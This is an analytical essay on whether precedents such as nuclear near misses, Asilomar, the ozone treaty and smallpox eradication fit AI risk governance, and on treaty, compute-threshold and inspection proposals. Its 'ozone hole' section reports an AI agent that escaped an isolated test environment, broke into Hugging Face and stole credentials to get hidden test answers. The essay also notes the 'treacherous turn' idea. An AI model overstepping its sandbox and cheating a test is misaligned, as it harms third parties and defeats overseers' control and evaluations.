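No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) argues that the world has been lucky. It lists 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which somebody might have used one, including the Cuban Missile Crisis. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack because of a training tape. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would be much larger. Lewis and colleagues stress that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying their instructions.

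Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He rates them from "not-so-close" to "very distant" and finds that the people in charge were, with rare exceptions, careful and responsible. On this view, Petrov's good judgement was one of the safeguards. The dispute is largely about whether another officer would have made the same decision, and nobody can test that now.

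It has large consequences for the total risk. If each of the 13 incidents had a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance that at least one would do so was 12 per cent. If each had a 5 per cent chance, it was about even:

1 − 0.99<sup>13</sup> ≈ 0.12

1 − 0.95<sup>13</sup> ≈ 0.49

The list is also incomplete. Lewis and colleagues note that little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea.

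Nuclear weapons are hard to classify. Adding them to the original three cases raises Laplace's estimate from 0.6 to 0.67 if eighty years without nuclear war counts as containment, and lowers it to 0.5 if not. It seems better not to count it as containment, since thousands of warheads remain and the last treaty limiting the largest arsenals has expired.

### Scientists who stopped their own work

Biologists have sometimes held back before anybody was hurt. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one species into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a relative of the bacteria in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to pause certain kinds of recombinant DNA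 experiments.

About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that matched the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for the scientists it funded, then relaxed them within a few years because no harm had appeared.

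As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the pause, but it was short and the field was small. The dangers also seem to have been much lower than people feared, so there may have been no disaster to prevent. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the secret Soviet weapons programme later used genetic engineering.

Nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium. Natural proteins are made of "left-handed" building blocks, whereas a mirror bacterium's proteins would be made of right-handed ones, and its other molecules would be reversed too. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that such an organism might spread among people,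 animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create one.

The warning about mirror bacteria is a better example of foresight than Asilomar, because the scientists proposed giving up a goal instead of pausing. The goal was also fairly easy to give up. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and chemists can make mirror-image molecules for drugs without creating a living cell. The warning is weak evidence of whether scientists would stop if they were close to a valuable product and a rival country was not stopping.

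### What survivors cannot find in their history

No society can find its own extinction in its records, because people can observe only outcomes that leave someone alive. This bias is an observation selection effect.

To see how much the past can show, compare two guesses about the risk of nuclear war, 0.1 per cent a year and 1 per cent a year. The chance of getting through 80 years without a war is:

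0.999<sup>80</sup> ≈ 0.92 at the lower risk

0.99<sup>80</sup> ≈ 0.45 at the higher risk

Eighty years of peace therefore favours the lower figure by about two to one, so somebody who first thought the two equally likely should now give the lower one about a two in three chance. This is weak evidence, since a world with the higher risk would still have avoided war almost half the time. The record is stronger evidence against very high estimates, because at 5 per cent a year the chance of 80 peaceful years would be less than 2 per cent.

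Even the lower risk, if it never falls, gives a 39 per cent chance of at least one nuclear war over 500 years. Controlling smallpox required one successful campaign and then safe laboratories, but governments have to keep avoiding nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist.

Humanity has survived for 200,000 years because the worst supervolcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts are rare, not because people contained them. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses a formula that puts the yearly chance of a disaster that has not happened in n years at 1/(3n). Over 200,000 years, this gives a yearly chance of extinction from natural causes of about two in a million. But Baum doubts that this is very informative about modern civilisation, which is very new and could collapse in ways that hunter-gatherer societies could not.

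### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers think survival is even weaker evidence than these calculations imply. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) sets out the idea in a simple model. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the chance that humans exist afterwards if it does. Among the possible histories that contain humans today, the share with a catastrophe in their past is:

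P × Q / (1 − P + P × Q)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Only 1 in 11 of the histories in which people survive would include the catastrophe, so survivors who judged the risk by counting past catastrophes would put it at about 9 per cent instead of 50. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow".

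In the nuclear example, the argument weakens the evidence from 80 years of peace by an amount that depends on how deadly a war would be. The table assumes at most one war.

| Chance that people survive a nuclear war to look back | How strongly 80 years of peace favours a 0.1% risk over a 1% risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0% | 1 to 1 (no evidence at all) |

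The shadow matters most for hazards that would kill everybody. It hardly matters for nuclear weapons if nuclear war would very probably leave survivors, as most researchers think. Baum reports that in 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried several ways of correcting for the bias in estimates of natural extinction risks and found that it made little difference.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). In the model, the existence of humans today is a given, and only what they would find in their past counts as evidence. But if the risk had been high, humans would probably not be here, so their existence is itself evidence that the risk was low. Counting that evidence restores the original two to one. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad could never have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably suspect that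 the marksmen meant to miss.

The disagreement is about whether survival is something people have learned or merely a condition of their asking the question. For nuclear war, Thomas's side seems stronger. Someone born in 1940 was alive before the risk began, could have wondered in 1945 whether humanity would last, and has since learned that it did. Catastrophes that would have prevented humans from evolving are a harder case, because nobody existed beforehand to make a prediction.

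Evidence that does not depend on human survival avoids the problem. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses the age of the Earth to estimate the risk of cosmic events that destroy whole planets. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, because few later ones would have lasted long enough for life to evolve. The Earth formed fairly late, so such events must be rare, probably less than one per planet in a billion years. This method cannot estimate the risk from nuclear weapons, which may not exist anywhere else, but people survive close calls and can count them. How close those 13 incidents came to disaster may therefore be better evidence about the risk than the 80 years without nuclear war.

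### Hazards that allow no second attempt

The main reason to discount the record is that people dealt with ozone depletion and smallpox by making mistakes and correcting them. The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak, and its members later tightened it. India spent a decade counting vaccinations before it began searching for cases. Illegal CFC-11 emissions went on for about five years before anyone reported them, and the ozone layer survived. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error.

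The same success rate leads to very different prospects with and without a second chance. Take Laplace's 0.6 at face value. If a failure does limited damage and people can try three times, the chance that at least one attempt works is:

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94

If people instead face three hazards in turn, and failing to contain any one of them is fatal, the chance of surviving all three is:

0.6³ ≈ 0.22

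Most hazards are somewhere between these extremes. Climate change does visible damage early, but by the time people have learned from it, much of the warming will be permanent on any human timescale. People had time to correct ozone depletion partly by luck, because the damage would have happened much faster if industry had used bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds.

People do not always need a disaster before they act. Americans began giving up spray cans because of Molina and Rowland's warning, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. But governments did not agree on binding worldwide cuts until after the British survey had found the Antarctic hole. Foresight alone was enough for spray cans and mirror bacteria, where the sacrifice was small. Even visible damage did not always persuade people to make larger sacrifices. Baruch's plan failed, although he presented it less than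 a year after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

People can also learn from near misses. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate quickly. But a near miss is less persuasive than a disaster, and governments can keep it secret. Researchers still disagree about whether these incidents were near misses.

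## Which features of these hazards does AI share?

People who fear advanced AI worry mainly about misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that somebody deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people cannot stop them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants governments to require tests for both, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adds slower harms, such as mass unemployment and concentrated power, that could occur without any one system going wrong.

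An engineered pandemic could be catastrophic, but loss of control is the main reason people call AI an existential risk. If AI systems became far more capable than people, they might prevent people from ever regaining control.

Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Ord also puts the risk from AI over the next century at about 1 in 10, a hundred times his figure for climate change. Sceptics doubt that AI will transform the world so quickly. They point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports. All these estimates rest on judgement,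 because there are no past cases to count.

| | Ozone depletion | Smallpox | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | About a dozen CFC makers | None (a natural disease) | Billions of emitters | A handful of leaders, with others months behind |
| Safe substitute | Yes, within a few years | Not needed, and a vaccine existed | Increasingly | Only in part |
| Harm measurable early | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small failures, but not the worst harm |
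| Speed | Decades | Weeks between cases | Decades to centuries | Months to years |
| Reversible | Mostly, over decades | Outbreaks could be stopped | Hardly | Sometimes, but perhaps not after loss of control |
| Money and military value | Little of either | Little money, some military value | Very large sums | Very large sums and great military value |
| Compliance | Easy to check, with gaps | Easy for the disease, hard for secret laboratories | Fairly easy for CO₂ | Hard |

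### A few leaders and many followers

The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon recalls in an interview for Your Undivided Attention's *The Crisis That United Humanity* that perhaps a dozen companies made CFCs when the ozone hole appeared. Development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is at least as concentrated. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Training such models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few factories can make. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security for Anthropic, told the US Senate that access to these chips and the tools for making them was the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up.

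But AI is much easier to copy than a chemical factory. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of. Anybody with suitable computers can run these "open-weight" models or retrain them to remove their safeguards. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading models. If the leading developers stopped work and the others kept up their pace, a six-month gap would close in six months, and the others would then move ahead. They might take longer in practice, since they would have no new work to imitate.

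The small number of leading developers therefore helps more with some harms than with others. The first AI system that people cannot control would probably come from one of them. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with a weapon, and more people can run a model of any given ability each year. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, quotes researchers at the institute GovAI who argue that controlling which systems developers build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They conclude that societies also need to prepare for the harm.

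### What would replace dangerous AI?

An AI model's useful abilities are often the same as its dangerous ones, whereas refrigerators worked just as well without CFCs. The skills that let a model break into computers also help it defend them, as the computer scientist John Thickstun points out in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

The closest substitute for more advanced AI may be the AI that people already have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose halting dangerous advances while people keep using today's safe applications. Giving up those advances would be a larger sacrifice than giving up spray cans, because they might speed up medical research and much else.

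Another possibility is that developers could make powerful AI safe if governments insisted. Solomon gives the encouraging example of the 1970 US Clean Air Act, which required carmakers to cut several pollutants from new cars by 90 per cent, although nobody yet knew how. Industry leaders told Congress that this was impossible, but a General Motors engineer privately told a committee aide that the company could build a clean car if Congress told it to. Carmakers met the target a few years late, with the help of the catalytic converter.

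Regulators could check whether the carmakers had succeeded by measuring exhaust emissions. Nobody has an equally reliable test of whether an AI system will stay under control. A substitute can also do hidden harm. Some HFCs, for example, warm the climate thousands of times more per molecule than carbon dioxide, and *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) describes the switch to them as trading an acute crisis for a chronic one.

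### How fast it grows and whether people could undo it

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs. If governments took as long after the 2023 open letter on extinction risk from AI, they would sign an AI treaty in 2036. An expert panel that reported every four years, as the ozone treaty's panels do, could have reported just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and not again until November 2026.

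AI development may speed up further because AI systems do a growing share of the research. Rendall and colleagues think this process may already have begun, since AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. IFP, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to prepare to "pace" such automated research through international coordination.

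Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI. At that rate, 130 years' worth of ordinary progress would occur during thirteen years of negotiation. The sceptics' point about procurement and production suggests a slower pace for factories and armies, but it is less reassuring about software, which can spread around the world in a day.

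Solomon suggests asking of any hazard how hard a mistake would be to undo. Ozone depletion is fairly reversible, since the layer should recover within a few decades, as Drollette (2023) notes in *Interview with Susan Solomon*. AI mistakes vary more. A company can switch off a model on its own computers in minutes, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Smallpox raises a similar problem, since nobody can be sure that every forgotten vial has turned up, but a laboratory cannot copy a vial as easily as people can copy weights. Loss of control over AI would be the hardest mistake to undo, because people would have lost the means of correcting it.

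### Money, weapons and the temptation to race

In 1973, the American spray-can business was worth about $3 billion and refrigeration and air conditioning about $5.5 billion, according to Solomon's book, which the podcast's hosts quote. Together that is very roughly $60 billion in today's money. According to Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, investors are betting hundreds of billions of dollars that AI will bring huge profits, although most major AI companies are not yet profitable. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has a market value of more than $5 trillion.

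The contrast is even greater for the companies involved. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, so it could give them up and sell something else, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell almost nothing but AI. Solomon thinks this is a major difference, because CFC makers had little to gain by holding on to their product, while AI companies could make enormous profits.

CFCs also had little military value, whereas many people expect AI to decide the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that a US congressional commission proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. They think racing would be a mistake, partly because China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence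 could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, because the rival could take countermeasures. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) gives differing views on whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before AI reaches human level.

In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, act65 considers two rivals racing to build AGI and ranks the outcomes for each from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Each rival is therefore better off racing, whatever the other does. act65 thinks climate change is different because everybody does best by cooperating in the long run. But the contrast is weaker in the short run, when a country can gain by leaving emissions cuts to others.

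These rankings assume that the winner keeps control of its AI. Suppose instead that any race carries a chance p of losing control, which leaves both rivals with 0, and treat the rankings as amounts. Against a rival that holds back, racing is worth 4 × (1 − p), compared with 3 for restraint. It therefore pays only if:

4 × (1 − p) > 3, or p < 1/4

If p is higher, neither rival wants to race alone, and both can hold back as long as each trusts the other to do the same. If one is already racing, the other still does better by racing too, because 2 × (1 − p) is more than 1 × (1 − p). The payoffs are invented, so the figure of a quarter means little, but the calculation does suggest why beliefs about loss of control matter so much for diplomacy. Governments that take the danger seriously mainly need assurance that their rivals will hold back, while governments that dismiss it have a reason to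 race even against a rival they trust.

Smallpox shows how military value can undermine cooperation. The Soviet Union worked with the United States against the disease while secretly weaponizing the virus. The same AI model might help both a hospital and an army, so governments would find it hard to cooperate on medical uses while competing over military ones.

### Could anyone check?

Officials could count CFCs as they left a few factories and crossed borders, but Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". The hardware is easier to count than the software. *Governing the Unprecedented* cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, and consumption on that scale is hard to hide. But inspectors outside a data centre cannot easily tell whether its chips are training a forbidden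 model or answering customers' questions.

When factories in China broke the CFC rules, the gas entered air that anybody could sample. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace, so in this respect AI is closer to the secret Soviet weapons laboratories. Scher and colleagues make verification central to their proposal because the United States and China don't trust each other. The two governments have not yet built a verification system, and IFP recommends that they start preparing one together.

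### Has AI had its ozone hole?

The ozone hole was persuasive because it appeared in decades of consistent measurements, which satellites soon confirmed. It showed that a large loss of ozone was possible, since one had already happened, but it did not settle the cause.

The best-known candidate for an equivalent in AI occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could exploit software weaknesses, and it had loosened their usual safeguards. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how an agent running on the models escaped a test environment that was meant to be isolated, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers to the test. The agent obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal data.

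Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Observers called the attack the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that the company described the incident as a "warning shot" to the world.

Experts disagreed about what the incident meant. Alan Woodward, a computer security specialist at the University of Surrey, said the agent had not gone rogue, because it was given a task and cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that "rogue" was fair in one sense, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to pass a test. Stephen Casper of Harvard University thought OpenAI had contained and monitored the agent poorly. Thickstun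 noted that stories about dangerous models also suit a company that wants investors to think its models are powerful.

Resources calls another 2026 event a "warning shot", when Anthropic alerted the world to the power of its Mythos model, which could disrupt power grids and banking systems. That warning concerned a model's abilities, whereas the Hugging Face attack involved models' actual behavior.

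The Hugging Face attack shows that current models sometimes break rules to finish a task, and that a leading company can fail to contain them. People who called such behaviour pure speculation were wrong. But neither event shows that a more capable model would try to keep power over people, or succeed. The Antarctic measurements recorded ozone loss, which was part of the harm scientists feared, while the attack was a small failure that may or may not lead to something much worse.

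AI also lacks an agreed measure of danger comparable to the Dobson unit for ozone. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Companies hold most of the data, and Joshua Saxe, a security researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, wanted OpenAI to share more of it so that other scientists could examine the failure. Good test results may also be misleading, a problem that CFCs did not pose because they destroy ozone in the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. Grey and Segerie describe a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well during training and pursues different goals once it is powerful enough.

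Even a clearer warning might not lead to action. *Notes from the other existential risk* compares the Hugging Face attack with climate disasters such as Hurricane Sandy in 2012. People are shocked, somebody offers a reassuring explanation, and the media move on to other stories. After the Hugging Face attack, the explanation was that OpenAI had deliberately loosened the safeguards. The essay adopts the historian Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change needs a crisis, a popular movement and ready ideas at the same time, and concludes that AI safety lacks the movement. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

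Solomon also stresses public pressure, and credits action on ozone to the problem being personal, perceptible and practical to solve. One of the podcast's hosts replied that AI does not yet feel personal enough for enough people to fear it. In a survey by Anthropic that the climate essay cites, 64 per cent of people were worried about losing jobs to AI and 27 per cent about AI escaping control. The hosts hope that chatbots posing as companions could make the risks feel personal. That might build support for regulation, but rules that protect children from chatbots would do little to keep a superintelligent system under control. Fear of skin cancer, by contrast, led people to support phasing out CFCs, the measure that would prevent the worst outcome of ozone depletion.

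### Which precedent fits best?

The podcast's producer, the Center for Humane Technology, presents the Montreal Protocol as a model for coordination on AI, but others see it as a special case. In an online discussion that Dlal started in 2024, one commenter called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with few factories and simple substitutes. Someone replied that AI is also concentrated, in a handful of laboratories in one country, so a short pause would not be very hard. AI does resemble the CFC industry in its number of leading companies, but it lacks the other features that made ozone easy, and open-weight models limit what a pause by those companies could achieve.

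Resources prefers the comparison with climate change and calls AI "like climate change on steroids". Both hazards are global and perhaps irreversible, and Weitzman's case for insuring against unlikely disasters applies to both. On this view, the main difference is that AI leaves less time to respond. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (2025) also recommends climate governance as a model, but concedes that such governance has done more to keep the world's attention than to reduce emissions. That is a serious drawback in a model for AI, because the hazard from AI may grow faster than the climate warms. The comparison may also make AI look harder to govern than it is, because climate change has billions of emitters.

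The nuclear comparison has the most supporters among researchers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it. Nuclear technology and AI both have peaceful and military uses, and both have drawn great powers into competition. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors one of the clearest precedents for governing AI.

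NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the analogy. It argues that the United States and China both made a "category error" in 2025 by treating AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and treaties can limit. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over the industrial base behind it, including chips, factories and talented people. Other critics cited by Hatz add that private companies lead AI development, that software is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about the danger far more than they did about nuclear weapons.

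Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two things differ. Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. He concluded that developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time. His argument depends on how well secrets can be kept, not on whether AI resembles a bomb. Differences can be instructive too. If a nuclear policy worked because uranium is scarce and easy to detect, policymakers have reason not to expect a similar policy to work for software.

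In June 2026 Amodei compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He thinks the strongest systems may "perhaps relatively soon" look more like material for nuclear weapons, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). Changing the analogy as AI changes is sensible if governments notice the change in time, but it leaves open who decides when the first comparison no longer fits.

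### Disagreements that evidence could settle, and some it could not

Some of these disputes are about facts. The comparison with Montreal would be much stronger if open-weight models fell years behind the leaders, and very weak if they caught up. Engineers can find out whether inspectors could tell what a data centre is doing. China's intentions are also partly a factual question. NIPP thinks China wants to slow its rivals while it catches up. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that China, which climate campaigners once saw as an obstacle, now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels.

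Other disagreements are about what kind of hazard AI is, and more facts about today's models may not resolve them. People who mainly fear accidents will look to aviation, while those who fear terrorists will think of smallpox stocks or plutonium and want to keep dangerous models in few hands. A precedent for loss of control would have to be a hazard that could work against the people trying to contain it. CFCs, carbon dioxide and nuclear warheads cannot do that, and the smallpox virus could not evolve resistance to the vaccine. The nearest case in the history of eradication is malaria. Its parasite cannot plan, but it evolved resistance to drugs, which helped to defeat the first worldwide eradication campaign.

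## What have AI institutions and treaty proposals borrowed from these cases?

People drafting rules for AI have copied parts of the ozone and climate treaties, but they have taken more from nuclear and chemical arms control. By December 2026, there were scientific panels on AI and the United States was restricting exports of AI chips, but no treaty limited how powerful an AI system anyone could build.

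### Scientific panels

AI's nearest equivalent to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Contributors from 33 countries worked on the first edition, published in January 2025, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). A second edition followed in February 2026, with two short updates in between, so it is updated much more often than the ozone treaty's assessments, which come out every four years. Governments nominate advisers but, unlike with IPCC reports, do not approve the text line by line. This saves time but makes it easier for governments to ignore wording they never agreed to.

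In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created another body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members report every year on the benefits and risks of AI. The researchers Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis had recommended covering both, to keep as many countries as possible interested. The United States, home to the leading AI companies, voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

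The main difficulty for both panels is that nobody can yet measure the danger well. Small changes to the wording of a test can greatly alter a model's score. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, adds that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that could settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make one. Such a result would be closer to the evidence from the 1987 flights into the ozone hole than anything the panels have now.

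### A framework convention, then protocols

The Vienna Convention committed governments to research on ozone, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. AI already has a framework convention, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024 as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit which models companies may train.

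José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour a broader framework convention, because governments can join one before they agree on the details. They acknowledge that it might stay vague, as the climate convention did for years. To prevent this, they propose that governments start by listing the future protocols, setting dates for negotiating them, and creating the body that will check compliance.

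The obvious objection to following the ozone precedent is that AI is developing much faster. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes ozone depletion as slow and roughly linear, and AI development as fast and exponential. CFC production did grow exponentially before 1974, but far more slowly than the computing power used to train leading AI models, which has grown four- to fivefold a year. Because of the difference in speed, Finke would reverse the order used for ozone by setting binding limits from the first day and negotiating later about when to relax them.

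### Limits that tighten

The Montreal Protocol's members could tighten its limits without a new treaty. Most AI treaty proposals copy this feature for limits on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute is easier to measure than danger.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. President Joe Biden's executive order required companies to report models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review are mostly stricter, with thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This ten-thousandfold range suggests that people know little about how much training computation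 makes a model dangerous.

A compute limit has to keep tightening just to stay equally strict. A tonne of CFC-12 destroys as much ozone now as it did in 1987, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls threefold, the time it takes to fall a hundredfold is:

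log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

At the fastest estimate it would take just over a year. Some researchers therefore want experts to revise the threshold every couple of months.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has the opposite worry. In October 2026 he criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating every model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a frontier system. More companies will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, and Sacks warned that the bill would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point if the aim is to regulate only the leading companies. But keeping a dangerous ability out of everyone's reach requires lowering the threshold over time and regulating smaller companies as they become able to build models with that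 ability.

### Trade limits and shared benefits

The ozone treaty banned trade with non-members, which made it expensive for countries to stay out. The closest existing tool for AI is the US export controls on advanced chips, in place since 2022. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. A handful of governments could therefore deny advanced chips to almost anyone without persuading most of the world to join a treaty.

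But the American controls are meant to hold back China, not to encourage countries to join a treaty. China cannot get the chips by accepting safety rules. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A treaty like Montreal would instead offer the chips to any country that accepted its limits. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and the more it succeeds, the less a future treaty could offer it.

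The Montreal Protocol also paid poorer countries to switch chemicals. The AI equivalent is benefit sharing, which could mean access to models, computing power or a joint laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and benefit sharing are the most promising incentives for joining a treaty. Progress on benefit sharing has been slow. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity, but he did not tie the money to limits on AI.

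Paying countries to cooperate probably matters less for AI than it did for ozone. Paying China and India to avoid CFCs protected the ozone layer directly, but most countries that would want help with AI are far from being able to build a frontier model. Sharing benefits with them might make a treaty fairer and more popular, but the United States and China, the two countries whose restraint matters most, don't need the help.

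### Inspection

The Montreal Protocol relied on countries' own reports, so AI proposals borrow their inspection methods from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear plants, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows "challenge inspections", in which one member country can demand a visit to a suspicious site in another.

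An AI inspectorate would mostly watch chips. Inspectors could use sales records, heat and electricity use to look for data centres. Once inside, they could install cameras, measure the traffic between chips, or rerun a sample of the operator's declared work. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does, so slow cables could make large-scale training impractical while leaving existing services running.

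No country has yet accepted foreign inspectors on these terms. Armies and intelligence agencies will resist letting foreigners into their data centres, and companies will worry about trade secrets. The testing that government institutes do now is voluntary. The British and American institutes, for example, jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The British institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe.

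### Three draft treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft treaty. Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder "conditional" treaty and describe a draft by Tolga Bilge that would move the most advanced AI work into one international laboratory.

| | Scher and colleagues | Conditional treaty | Bilge's draft |
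|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training, and research that makes training more efficient | Development of models that fail an audit | Who may train large models |
| Trigger | More than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | A compute threshold for audits, then a finding of unacceptable risk | 10<sup>23</sup> operations: joint laboratory only; 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>: nobody |
| Who checks | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors on site | A network of national AI safety institutes | An international commission |

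Scher and colleagues propose banning all training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers would have to hand over their code and data beforehand and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Anybody with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building. The reason for that number is arithmetical. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them working flat out would reach the prohibited level in:

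10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about two years

Sixteen chips could reach the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> in about a week, so the rule is much better at preventing very large secret runs than medium-sized ones. Someone might also link many small clusters together, so the draft bans research into training models that way. It also bans research into more efficient algorithms and chips.

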